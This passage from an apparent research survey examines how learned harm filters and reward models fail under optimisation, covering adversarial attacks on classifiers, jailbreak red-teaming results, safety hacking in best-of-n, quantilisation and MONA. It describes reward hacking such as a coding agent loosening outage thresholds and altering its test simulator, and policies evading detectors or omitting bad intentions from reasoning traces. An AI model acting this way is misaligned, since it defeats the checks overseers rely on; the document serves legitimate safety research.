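Sampling sentences until one passes the classifier is a mild kind of search, and its risk varies between prompts. Suppose the classifier misses 0.08% of injurious sentences and accepts 75% of harmless ones, roughly the rates in the test. If 2.4% of the sentences proposed for a prompt are injurious, an accepted sentence is injurious about 1 time in 38,000. For a prompt from the middle of a battle, where 99% of the proposed sentences are injurious, the figure is about 1 in 10. The researchers' estimate accounts for this by giving more weight to prompts for which few sentences pass.

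### Three rounds of adversarial training

Adversarial training means looking for inputs that a model gets wrong and then training it on them. Redwood did this in three rounds. Contractors first wrote injurious passages that the classifier scored as safe. GPT-3 then paraphrased those passages, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier still scored as safe. Finally, contractors rewrote passages with a tool that showed which words most affected the score and suggested replacements. People labelled all the results, and the three rounds added 1,492, 12,514 and 4,904 training examples respectively. The researchers removed an equal number of ordinary examples each time, so that any improvement would come from the kind of data and not the amount.

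Ziegler and colleagues then measured how long contractors took to find a new failure. The table gives the averages, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Classifier | Minutes per failure, no tool | Minutes per failure, with tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 (16–24) | 13 (12–14) |
| After all three rounds | 44 (31–67) | 26 (24–29) |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time in both cases. Passages that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, which suggests the training removed some weaknesses without adding many new ones.

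Performance on ordinary examples did not change. All four classifiers (the original and one after each round) missed two or three of the 2,447 injurious examples and flagged between 24.5% and 27.8% of the harmless ones. But this test could not have detected a modest improvement, because a classifier with half the original miss rate would still miss one on average.

At a failure rate of 0.003%, someone checking the system's output at random would have to read about 33,000 sentences to find one failure, whereas a contractor with the tool needed 13 minutes. The comparison slightly exaggerates the filter's weakness, because contractors could write sentences that the language model would almost never propose. The researchers allowed this because they expected that a powerful AI system might one day try to get around its filters, and they wanted to find every weakness such a system could use.

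### The researchers' later assessment

Redwood originally aimed to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never wrote a sentence describing an injury. The researchers later said they had fallen well short of this and their first announcement had been too positive. After publication, one of them used the tool for about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a character plainly dies a violent death. The classifier gave the passage a 0.1% chance of containing an injury.

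They had several explanations. The contractors had to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, such as a hint that someone had died earlier. The training data therefore contained few blatant failures. The classifier was also too small to learn much from the examples it was trained on. At a threshold of 50%, it classed more than 99% of the tool-assisted validation examples as harmless, although people had labelled about two thirds of them injurious. The researchers suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks, which would not help against other kinds of attack.

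They did not conclude that adversarial training cannot work. They had updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted examples, and thought frequent updates would have forced contractors to find new kinds of failure. But the experiment gives little reason to credit adversarial training with the low failure rate on ordinary stories. The original classifier had already reached that rate, mainly because the threshold was strict.

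### Newer harm classifiers under attack

Larger models might gain more from adversarial training. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers of many sizes on automated attacks and compared the computing power used for attack and defence. At every size they tested, doubling the computing power on both sides made attacks succeed more often. This advantage for the attacker shrank as the classifiers grew, so attacking very large ones might eventually take more computing power than defending them. One of the tasks was to judge harmlessness, but the classifiers were only about 60% to 70% accurate on it before any attack, so the evidence about harm in particular is weak.

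Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers learn from synthetic examples to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that, in a random sample of attacks by human testers, about 14% succeeded against a model with ordinary safety training. The rate fell to 2% when a classifier also screened the requests, and to 0.5% when another screened the answers as well.

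In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) had people attack four designs of the filter. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever one attack strategy got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. An answer counted as detailed if it met at least half as many grading criteria as an unguarded model's answer.

| Filter design | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
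|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One check on request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap check first, costlier check if flagged | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

Together, the three newer designs had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate of the oldest design. These counts are too small to rank the newer designs. The production version would have had about 1.7 vulnerabilities at the rate of the two designs before it, so finding one is not evidence of an improvement. No attack on the production version got answers to all eight questions in an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts. However, experts working outside the main test used automated tools and considerable effort to find general attacks on the design whose first check uses little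 compute.

The production version combines a classifier that reads the text with a probe that reads the chatbot's internal activations. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attacks, the probe's scores and a text classifier's were less correlated than those of two text classifiers. The combination also stopped more attacks than either part alone. Combining different kinds of judges is a more promising way to reduce shared errors than adding another judge of the same kind.

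Many open guard models are far less reliable. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested models from several companies and found none that rarely made both errors, missing harmful prompts and flagging harmless ones. Llama Guard models missed between 78% and 96% of harmful prompts and flagged almost no harmless ones. A stricter model, Granite 3.2, missed 51% of harmful prompts and flagged 34% of harmless ones. The test included attacks written by the researchers, so the miss rates on everyday requests are probably lower.

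### Choosing the highest reward among accepted outputs

All these tests measure how hard it is for people to get something harmful past a filter, but they do not cover a system that searches the accepted outputs for the one with the highest reward. This search would be harmless if the filter were perfect. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that if a filter prevents every violation and otherwise interferes as little as possible, an agent trained behind it converges to the best safe policy.

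Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) analyse imperfect filters in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. A policy draws $N$ outputs independently for a given prompt. A filter accepts those whose predicted safety is at least $b$, and the system returns the accepted output with the highest learned reward $\hat r$. If the filter accepts none, the system returns nothing. They call it "safety hacking" when the returned output passes the filter but is unsafe. The term does not imply an intention to deceive.

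Let $A$ be the set of safe outputs that the filter accepts and $B$ the set of unsafe ones that it accepts. For any reward level $t$, define

$$\Psi_A(t) = \Pr[y \in A,\ \hat r(y) > t], \qquad \Psi_B(t) = \Pr[y \in B,\ \hat r(y) > t],$$

where $y$ is a single output from the policy. Wachi and colleagues prove that, whatever the value of $t$, the probability of returning an unsafe output is at least

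$$(1-\Psi_A(t))^N - (1-\Psi_A(t)-\Psi_B(t))^N.$$

The first term is the probability that no safe accepted output in the sample scores above $t$. The second is the probability that no accepted output, safe or unsafe, scores above $t$. The difference is the probability that at least one unsafe accepted output scores above $t$ and no safe one does, in which case the system returns an unsafe output. If 1% of all outputs are unsafe but accepted, and score higher than any safe accepted output, the bound is 63% at $N = 100$ and 99% at $N = 500$. A similar formula gives an upper bound.

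### When harm rises with the number of draws

The main theorem concerns very large $N$. The quantity $N\Psi_A(t)$ is the expected number of safe accepted outputs in the sample that score above $t$, and $N\Psi_B(t)$ is the expected number of unsafe ones. Suppose we can choose a level $t_N$ for each $N$ so that, as $N$ grows,

$$N\Psi_A(t_N) \to 0 \quad \text{and} \quad N\Psi_B(t_N) \to \infty.$$

The probability of returning an unsafe output tends to 1 if unsafe outputs are increasingly common, relative to safe ones, at the very highest rewards.

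A better filter does not necessarily change this. If it accepts a thousand times fewer unsafe outputs at every reward level, $\Psi_B$ falls by a factor of a thousand, but $N\Psi_B(t_N)$ still grows without limit, so the failure only takes more draws to appear. Preventing it would require a filter that rejects the unsafe outputs with the highest rewards, or a reward model that does not rank them so highly.

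Wachi and colleagues give a simple case in which the delay is easy to calculate. The policy has only two possible outputs, and the filter accepts both. The unsafe one has probability $\varepsilon$ and a slightly higher learned reward. The system returns it with probability

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^N,$$

which is at least $1-\delta$ once $N$ reaches $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$. Both the filter and the reward model can have very small average errors here, because each is wrong only about an output that the policy rarely writes. A filter that makes unsafe acceptances ten times rarer allows about ten times as many draws before the same risk arises.

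Redwood's system returned the first sentence its classifier accepted, so it never selected for reward. Suppose it had instead drawn many accepted sentences and returned the most exciting one, and that 0.003% of accepted sentences described an injury. If every sentence describing an injury were more exciting than every harmless one, the chance of returning one that described an injury would reach 5% at about 1,700 draws and 50% at about 23,000. Halving the share of sentences that described an injury would double both sample sizes.

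The theorem can also apply without mattering in practice. In the milder version of the 100,000-plan example, harmful plans score one standard deviation higher on average. If the bell curves extend without limit, the theorem's condition holds, and harm eventually becomes certain as the number of draws grows. But the probability of harm reaches one half only at around $10^{18}$ draws, far more than any developer would make.

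The failure comes much sooner when learned rewards vary more for unsafe outputs than for safe ones. Wachi and colleagues simulated a policy for which 2.5% of accepted outputs were unsafe. Safe outputs had a true reward of 0.8 and unsafe ones 0.2. The learned reward was the true reward plus random error, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe outputs and various values for unsafe ones. The table shows how often the system returned an unsafe output at $N = 8{,}192$.

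| Standard deviation of reward error on unsafe outputs | Unsafe outputs returned |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 69.7% |
| 1.0 | 99.96% |
| 1.2 | 99.98% |

The filter was equally good in every row. When the errors were equally variable for safe and unsafe outputs, searching made the system safer, because the best safe output almost always outscored the best unsafe one. When the errors on unsafe outputs were much larger, a few of those outputs got very high rewards by chance, and a larger sample was more likely to contain one.

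Reward models could plausibly make larger errors on unsafe outputs than on safe ones in practice. If developers include few or no harmful examples in a reward model's training data, the model has to extrapolate when it scores a harmful answer that gets past the filter.

### Two reward models, two directions

Wachi and colleagues also tested real models. They had a language model with 7 billion parameters write 256 responses to each of 714 harmful requests. One of two guard models, Llama Guard 3 or ShieldGemma, filtered the responses, and one of two reward models, Beaver or Skywork, ranked those that passed. They used a classifier from the HarmBench project to judge which responses were actually unsafe. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the system returned an unsafe response, excluding those where the filter accepted nothing.

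| Filter | Reward model | One draw | 256 draws | No safe response available (256 draws) | Unsafe response outscored a safe one (256 draws) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Beaver | 9.1 | 13.4 | 1.6 | 11.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Skywork | 9.1 | 6.8 | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| ShieldGemma | Beaver | 12.1 | 14.8 | 1.0 | 13.8 |

The last two columns split the result at 256 draws by cause. With a single draw, the system returns an unsafe response only because it has no alternative. It nearly always has a safe one at 256 draws, so most of the remaining harm comes from the ranking.

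The comparison between Beaver and Skywork is the most informative part of the experiment because only the reward model differed. The responses, the filter's decisions and the safety labels were the same, yet the effect reversed direction. Beaver is the helpfulness reward model from Dai and colleagues' *Safe RLHF*, which used a separate cost model for harm. That may be why Beaver often preferred an unsafe response, since a detailed answer to a harmful request can look more helpful than a refusal. If so, separating helpfulness from harm has a drawback when the harm filter is unreliable, because the reward model does not provide a second check against harmful responses.

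With Beaver, the rate rose by only 4.3 percentage points over 256 draws, far from the certainty described in the theorem for unlimited $N$. The rise with ShieldGemma was even smaller and fairly uncertain, and the researchers treat it only as supporting evidence. All the prompts were harmful requests, so we can infer little about ordinary use from these rates.

Another weakness is that a classifier, HarmBench, assigned the safety labels. As in Lee and colleagues' experiments with Jev, some of the "unsafe" responses may be harmless to a human reader, and the search could have favoured responses that HarmBench wrongly flags. The researchers also had GPT-5 mini score the returned responses for safety and usefulness. With Beaver, these scores also fell as $N$ grew, so HarmBench's errors are less likely to explain the whole effect.

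### Limiting the preference for high rewards

Search does less damage if the system favours high rewards without always taking the highest. Wachi and colleagues propose a method called constrained pessimistic sampling, which applies the approach of Huang and colleagues to the outputs that pass the filter. It first clips the learned reward to a fixed range, so that no output can have an extreme score. It then gives each accepted output $y$ the weight

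$$w(y) = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\tilde r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. Here $\tilde r$ is the clipped reward, and $\beta > 0$ controls how strongly the method favours high rewards, with smaller values favouring them more. The method chooses $\lambda$ so that the weights average 1.

No weight can exceed $1 + R/\beta$, where $R$ is the width of the clipped range. An accepted output is therefore at most $1 + R/\beta$ times as likely as it would be under a uniformly random choice. If a share $\kappa$ of the policy's accepted outputs is unsafe, the probability of returning an unsafe one is at most

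$$\left(1+\frac{R}{\beta}\right)\kappa,$$

however many outputs the policy draws. In the simulation, with $R = 4$, $\beta = 1$ and $\kappa = 2.5\%$, the limit is 12.5%, and the measured rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4%. With $\beta = 0.02$, which makes the method behave more like ordinary best-of-n, the rate reached 15.2% at 8,192 draws.

A better filter helps more when the weights are capped. Halving $\kappa$ then halves the limit on harm for any number of draws, whereas under ordinary best-of-n it may only double the number of draws before the system fails.

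The method cannot distinguish safe accepted outputs from unsafe ones, and it also weakens a reward model that ranks them well. With Skywork at 256 draws, it returned an unsafe response 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for ordinary best-of-n. A developer therefore needs to know how the reward model ranks the filter's mistakes. The theorem suggests having people label the accepted outputs with the highest rewards and checking whether unsafe ones become more common as the reward rises. A random sample of accepted outputs would be much less useful, because it would contain few of the outputs that a large search selects.

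## Whether stronger optimisers make the problem worse

Besides drawing more outputs, a stronger optimiser may use a more capable policy, which may understand its environment better and consider plans that a weaker one would not. Some researchers argue that such capability will eventually defeat any learned predictor of disapproval. A theorem from 2026 gives conditions under which a capable agent with an imperfect objective does worse than one that acts at random. Most predictors in use today do not meet those conditions, but predictors that judge the results of an agent's actions in the world come closer.

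### The nearest unblocked strategy

The alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the basic problem the "nearest unblocked strategy". If a system rates plan X highest and its developers add a penalty for X, the next-best plan is often a close variant that has the same result without triggering the penalty. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online encyclopaedia Arbital, describes a hypothetical system whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. After an upgrade it plans to give people heroin, so the developers penalise that. It then turns to cocaine, a new drug that isn't on any list, paying humans to administer heroin, and an advertising campaign for heroin. After each patch the system behaves well until it becomes capable enough to consider more plans.

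Similarly, the Road Runner agent found a place to die that the Blocker did not recognise, even though the agent did not understand the Blocker.

Arbital lists three preconditions for the problem. The system must be searching for something, so that whatever favoured a forbidden behaviour also favours its variants. The domain must be too rich for anyone to check all the variants. Noughts and crosses is simple enough that a developer can forbid the centre square and confirm that no other square works the same way. The system must also lack an exact definition of what people want. Chess is a rich domain, but a chess program has an exact definition of a win, so its developers don't need an endless series of patches.

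A learned predictor should do better than a list of patches because it generalises from examples. How much better depends on how its errors are distributed. Suppose the $k$ best plans for a task are all variants of one harmful idea, and the predictor misses 1% of such variants. If its errors are independent, at least one variant passes with probability

$$1 - 0.99^k,$$

which is 10% for ten variants, 63% for 100 and almost 100% for 1,000. If the predictor instead recognises the idea in all its forms or in none, the probability stays at 1% however many variants there are. A stronger optimiser finds more variants, so it increases the risk in the first case but not in the second.

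Real predictors fall somewhere between these extremes. Delphi's different verdicts on two phrasings of "genocide for the greater good" suggest that some errors are specific to one variant. The Arbital entry predicts many errors of this kind, because human categories are more complicated than they seem. For example, the single word "poisonous" refers to a very irregularly shaped set of molecules, which labelled examples are unlikely to cover fully. The entry therefore recommends letting a system use only approved kinds of plan, rather than any plan that nobody has forbidden.

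In the comments below the entry, Paul agrees with the reasoning but doubts that sensible developers would build a system that maximises something subject to improvised penalties, because this clearly wouldn't work. The reply is that advanced systems, including those designed to seek approval, will probably end up maximising something over a rich set of options anyway. Developers do build systems that maximise a reward minus a penalty, as in *Safe RLHF*. Their penalties are less crude than the patches in the story because they are learned from thousands of labelled examples, but the optimiser still searches for the best plan that avoids them.

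### A theorem about fixed objectives

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) formalises a version of this argument. A designer wants outcomes with a high true reward $r^*$ but cannot specify $r^*$ exactly, so the designer gives the agent a fixed proxy $\hat r$ before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns exactly how likely each outcome is under each policy, and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

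Both rewards depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent reached it. Marklund and colleagues call such objectives consequentialist, and use "deontological" for objectives that score the agent's actions directly. In one of their examples, a coding agent maintains software for an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could penalise either trick after discovering it, but could not list every trick beforehand.

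The definition of catastrophe uses two baselines:

- $V_0$ is the highest expected true reward that any policy can achieve if the designer picks it without information about the environment or about $r^*$.
- $\bar V$ is the expected true reward when a capable agent maximises the best reward function that the designer could pick with equally little information. The standard deviation of the true reward in this case is $\bar\sigma$.

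Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$, which lies between $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ and $V_0$. The safety of random behaviour is therefore an assumption of the model, not a result of the theorem. The assumption is reasonable in many settings. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by a random neural network falls over, whereas a superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world to achieve it.

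The theorem has two further conditions. Which outcomes are good must be independent of which outcomes the agent can reach, and the true rewards of different outcomes must be independent draws from one distribution. If the agent nevertheless performs at or above $V^\dagger$, then

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\max}}\; D\!\left(V^\dagger \,\Big\|\, \bar V + \tfrac{\bar\sigma}{2}\right).$$

Here $I(r^*;\hat r)$ is the information, in bits, that the proxy contains about the true reward. Each outcome has an average probability, taken over the possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about, and $p_{\max}$ is the highest of these averages. The function $D(a\|b) = a\log_2\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{1-b}$ is the KL divergence, in bits, between two yes-or-no events with probabilities $a$ and $b$. A proxy with less information than the right-hand side leads a capable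 agent to catastrophe.

A simple case shows where the two factors come from. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, any given outcome is attainable with probability 1 in 1,000, and a random policy leads to a safe outcome 95% of the time. A capable agent with an arbitrary goal is then safe only 1% of the time. The designer wants the capable agent to be safe at least 90% of the time, but does not know which outcomes will be attainable. If the outcomes are sorted into 1,000 groups, only one of which will be attainable, the proxy has to give its highest score to a safe outcome in at least 90% of the groups. This takes about 5.5 bits per group, or 5,500 bits altogether.

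If each outcome were attainable only one time in a billion, the designer would need 5.5 billion bits. A yes-or-no label provides at most one bit, so the 166,000 labels used for Redwood's injury classifier provide at most 166,000 bits. Predictors that start from a pretrained language model also benefit from what people have written about right and wrong, which may contain far more information than the labels.

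Marklund and colleagues think the designer would in practice need to supply a prohibitive amount of information. They suggest that specifying one outcome of the coding agent's work might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. But the designer only needs to identify some safe outcome, not specify a particular one. By the paper's formula, this takes about 10 bits if one outcome in 1,000 is safe, however long a full description of an outcome would be. It takes terabytes only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare.

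The paper also proves a more hopeful result, which it calls Goldilocks' law. It considers an agent that maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\hat r] - \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0),$$

where $P$ is the agent's distribution over policies, $P_0$ chooses evenly among the best uninformed policies, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of optimisation. However few bits the designer can provide, some proxy and some value of $\lambda$ let the agent do better than $V_0$, as long as some of the uninformed policies sometimes outperform others. This agrees with the rise and fall in the gold-model experiments, but it doesn't tell a developer which value of $\lambda$ to use.

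### Whether a predictor of disapproval meets the conditions

The theorem implies little about a guard model that scores a chatbot's replies. The outcome here is the reply itself, and the policy can write any reply, so $p_{\max}$ is 1. In the worked example, the bound would then fall from 5,500 bits to 5.5. The designer only has to identify one kind of safe reply, such as a refusal. In the Qwen3Guard experiment, the policy with a guard model as its only reward refused almost everything.

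The bound is more relevant to an agent whose outcomes are events in the world, such as changes to a power grid, because the designer can't know which of these events the agent will be able to cause. Approving of inaction takes very few bits if the predictor's input includes the agent's actions, but many more if its input is only outcomes, because doing nothing leads to a different outcome in every environment. The Atari Blockers evaluated actions, so the theorem does not apply to them directly.

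Predictors most clearly violate the condition that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, because they are useful only if similar outcomes tend to be similarly acceptable. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same reward, with independence only between groups. The bound then depends on how often an agent can reach a group. They argue that the bound would hardly change, because similar outcomes are about equally attainable. This is plausible for a narrow group, such as grid logs that differ only in their timestamps. But a capable agent could almost always reach a group as broad as "nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged", so the bound would be only a few bits. The question is whether a predictor can recognise even the strangest members of such a group, which is much the same as asking whether its errors are specific to each variant of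 a harmful plan.

The theorem assumes that the proxy stays fixed, which is not the case if people keep labelling the policy's current behaviour. Marklund and colleagues consider continued labelling a promising remedy, because the designer can correct the agent as it acts and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of. The theorem also assumes complete knowledge of the environment, which no current system has. Many AI systems stop learning before deployment, and Marklund and colleagues leave open when such systems would behave as if they were still maximising an objective.

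The theorem gives one set of conditions under which failure is certain, but a predictor that doesn't meet them can still fail, as the Road Runner Blocker shows.

### Agents that do not try to satisfy an evaluator

Turner and Baker (2022), in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, agree that no evaluator is likely to withstand a strong search. They conclude that developers should avoid building agents that search for whatever an evaluator scores highest. They compare a child who cares about working hard and behaving well with one who cares about doing what his mother would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. The two act alike at first, but as the second child becomes cleverer, he has more reason to look for plans that his mother would wrongly approve of. The first child has no such reason, because fooling his mother would not make him hard-working.

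On this view, greater capability makes the problem worse only if the agent aims for a high evaluation. Turner's later essay, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, argues that it is extremely hard, and unnecessary, to build an evaluator that withstands every possible input.

A related objection is that modelling typical good behaviour is much easier than building a predictor that withstands maximisation. Image generators produce convincing faces, for example, even though a search for the image that a face detector scores highest can produce something that looks nothing like a face. A system that generated plans the way image generators produce faces might never propose the strange plans that fool a predictor. The usual reply is that staying close to typical examples limits what the system can achieve, because a plan to solve an unsolved problem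 may have to look unusual.

One reader of *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* argued that planning is useful, so somebody has to find a way to make it safe unless developers can be persuaded to do without it. Turner replied that he objected only to designs that force developers to defend an evaluator against every possible plan, not to planning itself. Another reader warned that an agent that doesn't search for the best plan would lose to a competitor that does. Turner thought the opposite, because an agent that searches everywhere must spend effort both finding plans that would fool it and defending itself against them, while a sensible agent would avoid searching where such plans are found.

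The same reader then pointed out that people come up with dangerous ideas even without an evaluator to satisfy. Many adherents of destructive ideologies were sincerely trying to answer hard questions. An AI system that did as much thinking as a whole society might come across such ideas just as often. Turner accepted that this made dangerous ideas seem more common than he had assumed, but still thought an agent that cared about the right things would try to avoid its own errors.

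One commenter also asked how a parent would bring up the first child and not the second. This is the most important question for a predictor of disapproval, because developers usually instil values by training against some kind of evaluation. Turner's argument is about what a trained agent aims for, but training and best-of-n both search for whatever scores well. They can exploit a predictor's errors even if the agent doesn't aim to, as training did in Road Runner. An agent with better aims wouldn't deliberately search for those errors, but training and selection would still put pressure on the predictor.

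### Ability and incentive

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research organisation FAR.AI considers "helper" models that developers use to train or check a main system. The risk of exploitation depends on whether the main system can exploit the helper and whether it has an incentive to do so. The table gives FAR.AI's ratings, which it describes as subjective.

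| Use of the helper | Ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model for reinforcement learning | Medium | High | High |
| Assistant to human overseers (such as AI debate) | Medium | High | High |
| Source of behaviour to imitate | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitated model that consults copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tool | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

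An optimiser's ability to exploit the helper depends on its computing power and its access to the helper, which can range from a rough idea of how it works to its full code. A stronger optimiser therefore has more ability, but its incentive depends on how developers use the helper. Incentive explains some of the differences between the experiments described so far. The Pong agent had nothing to gain from a mistake by its Blocker, whereas the Road Runner agent could earn extra points from one.

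A less capable model can sometimes exploit a more capable one. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes an attack on KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. FAR.AI's researchers trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the opponent won 97% of its games. A policy trained against a predictor could likewise exploit it, even if the predictor is far more capable in general.

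More optimisation has not always made the problem worse. Gao and colleagues' larger policy exploited its proxy no sooner than their smaller one. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, harm that Jev passed with high confidence became rarer during training when Jev's probability was the reward. These experiments used small models that had easy ways to score well without exploiting the judge, so they are weak evidence about much more capable systems. They do show that the effect of a stronger optimiser depends on which behaviour the predictor and the task reward together favour.

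### Quantilisation

One way to limit the effect of strength is quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. The developer starts with a trusted distribution of plans, such as plans that people might write. The system ranks these by predicted quality and picks at random from the best fraction $q$, instead of taking the single best plan. No plan can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. If $h(y) \ge 0$ measures the harm that plan $y$ would do, then

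$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilised}}[h] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{trusted}}[h].$$

If one plan in a million from the trusted distribution causes a catastrophe, the catastrophe rate at $q = 0.01$ is at most one in 10,000. This bound doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy or on how well the system ranks the plans.

Best-of-n offers the same kind of guarantee as quantilisation. It can choose only from the plans it draws, so each plan is at most $n$ times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a single draw. Best-of-100 therefore has the same limit as quantilisation at $q = 0.01$. In the 100,000-plan example, where every harmful plan outscored every harmless one, both methods choose a harmful plan about 2% of the time. The guarantee depends on fixing $q$ or $n$ in advance, so a developer who keeps raising $n$ to get better results loses it.

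The bound is too weak in several common situations. A catastrophe rate of one in 10,000 may be acceptable for a single decision, but a system that makes 10,000 independent decisions at that rate has a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe. The bound is also too weak for tasks that need exceptional plans. If only one trusted plan in a million would succeed, $q$ has to be about one in a million for the system to succeed reliably, which raises the limit on the catastrophe rate to 100%.

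The method must also apply to whole plans, because quantilising each step separately at $q = 0.01$ can make a particular sequence of five steps $100^5$, or ten billion, times as likely. And the developer has to know that the trusted distribution is safe. To establish with 95% confidence that fewer than one plan in a million is catastrophic, someone would have to check about three million plans and find no catastrophes. If those checks rely on a learned predictor, the estimate will leave out any harm that the predictor misses.

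### Short-horizon training with learned approval

In myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), an overseer considers the long-term consequences of each action and approves or disapproves of it. The agent trains only to earn approval over the next few steps, so it gains nothing from an action whose benefit comes later unless the overseer already approves of that action. In Marklund and colleagues' terms, this moves the objective from outcomes towards actions.

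*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested whether MONA still works when a learned model provides the approval. Camera Dropbox is a game on a four-by-four grid in which the agent has to put an object in the right place while a camera watches. The agent can push a box in front of the camera and then score twice, which counts as reward hacking. MONA's developers released the data for the first two rows of the table, and the third row is Heath's best run with learned approval.

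| Training method | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

In the learned version, one classifier predicts the probability of intended behaviour and another predicts the probability of hacking. The agent's reward for an action is the first probability minus the second. In the best run, the classifiers trained on 512 examples and the agent looked only one step ahead.

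The absence of hacking is less encouraging than it seems, because the agent hardly learned to do anything. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had only one run. We can't tell from this experiment whether longer training would have produced an agent that did the task properly or one that exploited the classifiers.

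MONA also addresses only multi-step plans. If a learned overseer wrongly approves a single harmful action, a short-sighted agent can still learn to take it. The original MONA paper also notes that approval may depend too closely on the results the agent achieves, which at the extreme recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. A developer who trains the overseer on outcomes, as Heath did, therefore has to make sure that it learns to foresee problems such as a blocked camera and does not simply reward a high score.

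### Keeping a detector out of training

A developer can also keep one detector out of the training objective and use it only to check the policy. Training then does not directly reward the policy for evading that detector. Developers face the same choice with reasoning traces, the text that some models write before they answer. If a grader penalises signs of bad intentions there, the model may learn to leave them out and still act badly. In September 2026, OpenAI made a public statement on using graders with reasoning traces.

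Some optimisation pressure still reaches a detector that plays no part in the reward. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* notes that developers may use its results to abort a training run or change the settings, much as researchers can overfit to a test set by consulting it too often. Suppose a detector catches 95% of harmful policies and never flags a harmless one, and a developer repeats a training run until the resulting policy passes. The accepted policy has about a 0.6% chance of being harmful if 10% of runs produce a harmful policy, and about an 83% chance if 99% do. A flag is therefore most useful if the developer finds out what caused it and fixes the training process instead of just repeating the run.

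A very capable policy might also try to pass the check deliberately, if it knew the check existed and had its own long-term goals. FAR.AI considers this difficult, because the policy may not know what the check involves and cannot practise against it.

The detector also needs to make different mistakes from the predictor used in training. Otherwise a policy can learn to get past the detector without training against it. This may have happened with Qwen3Guard when Lee and colleagues used WildGuard as the reward.
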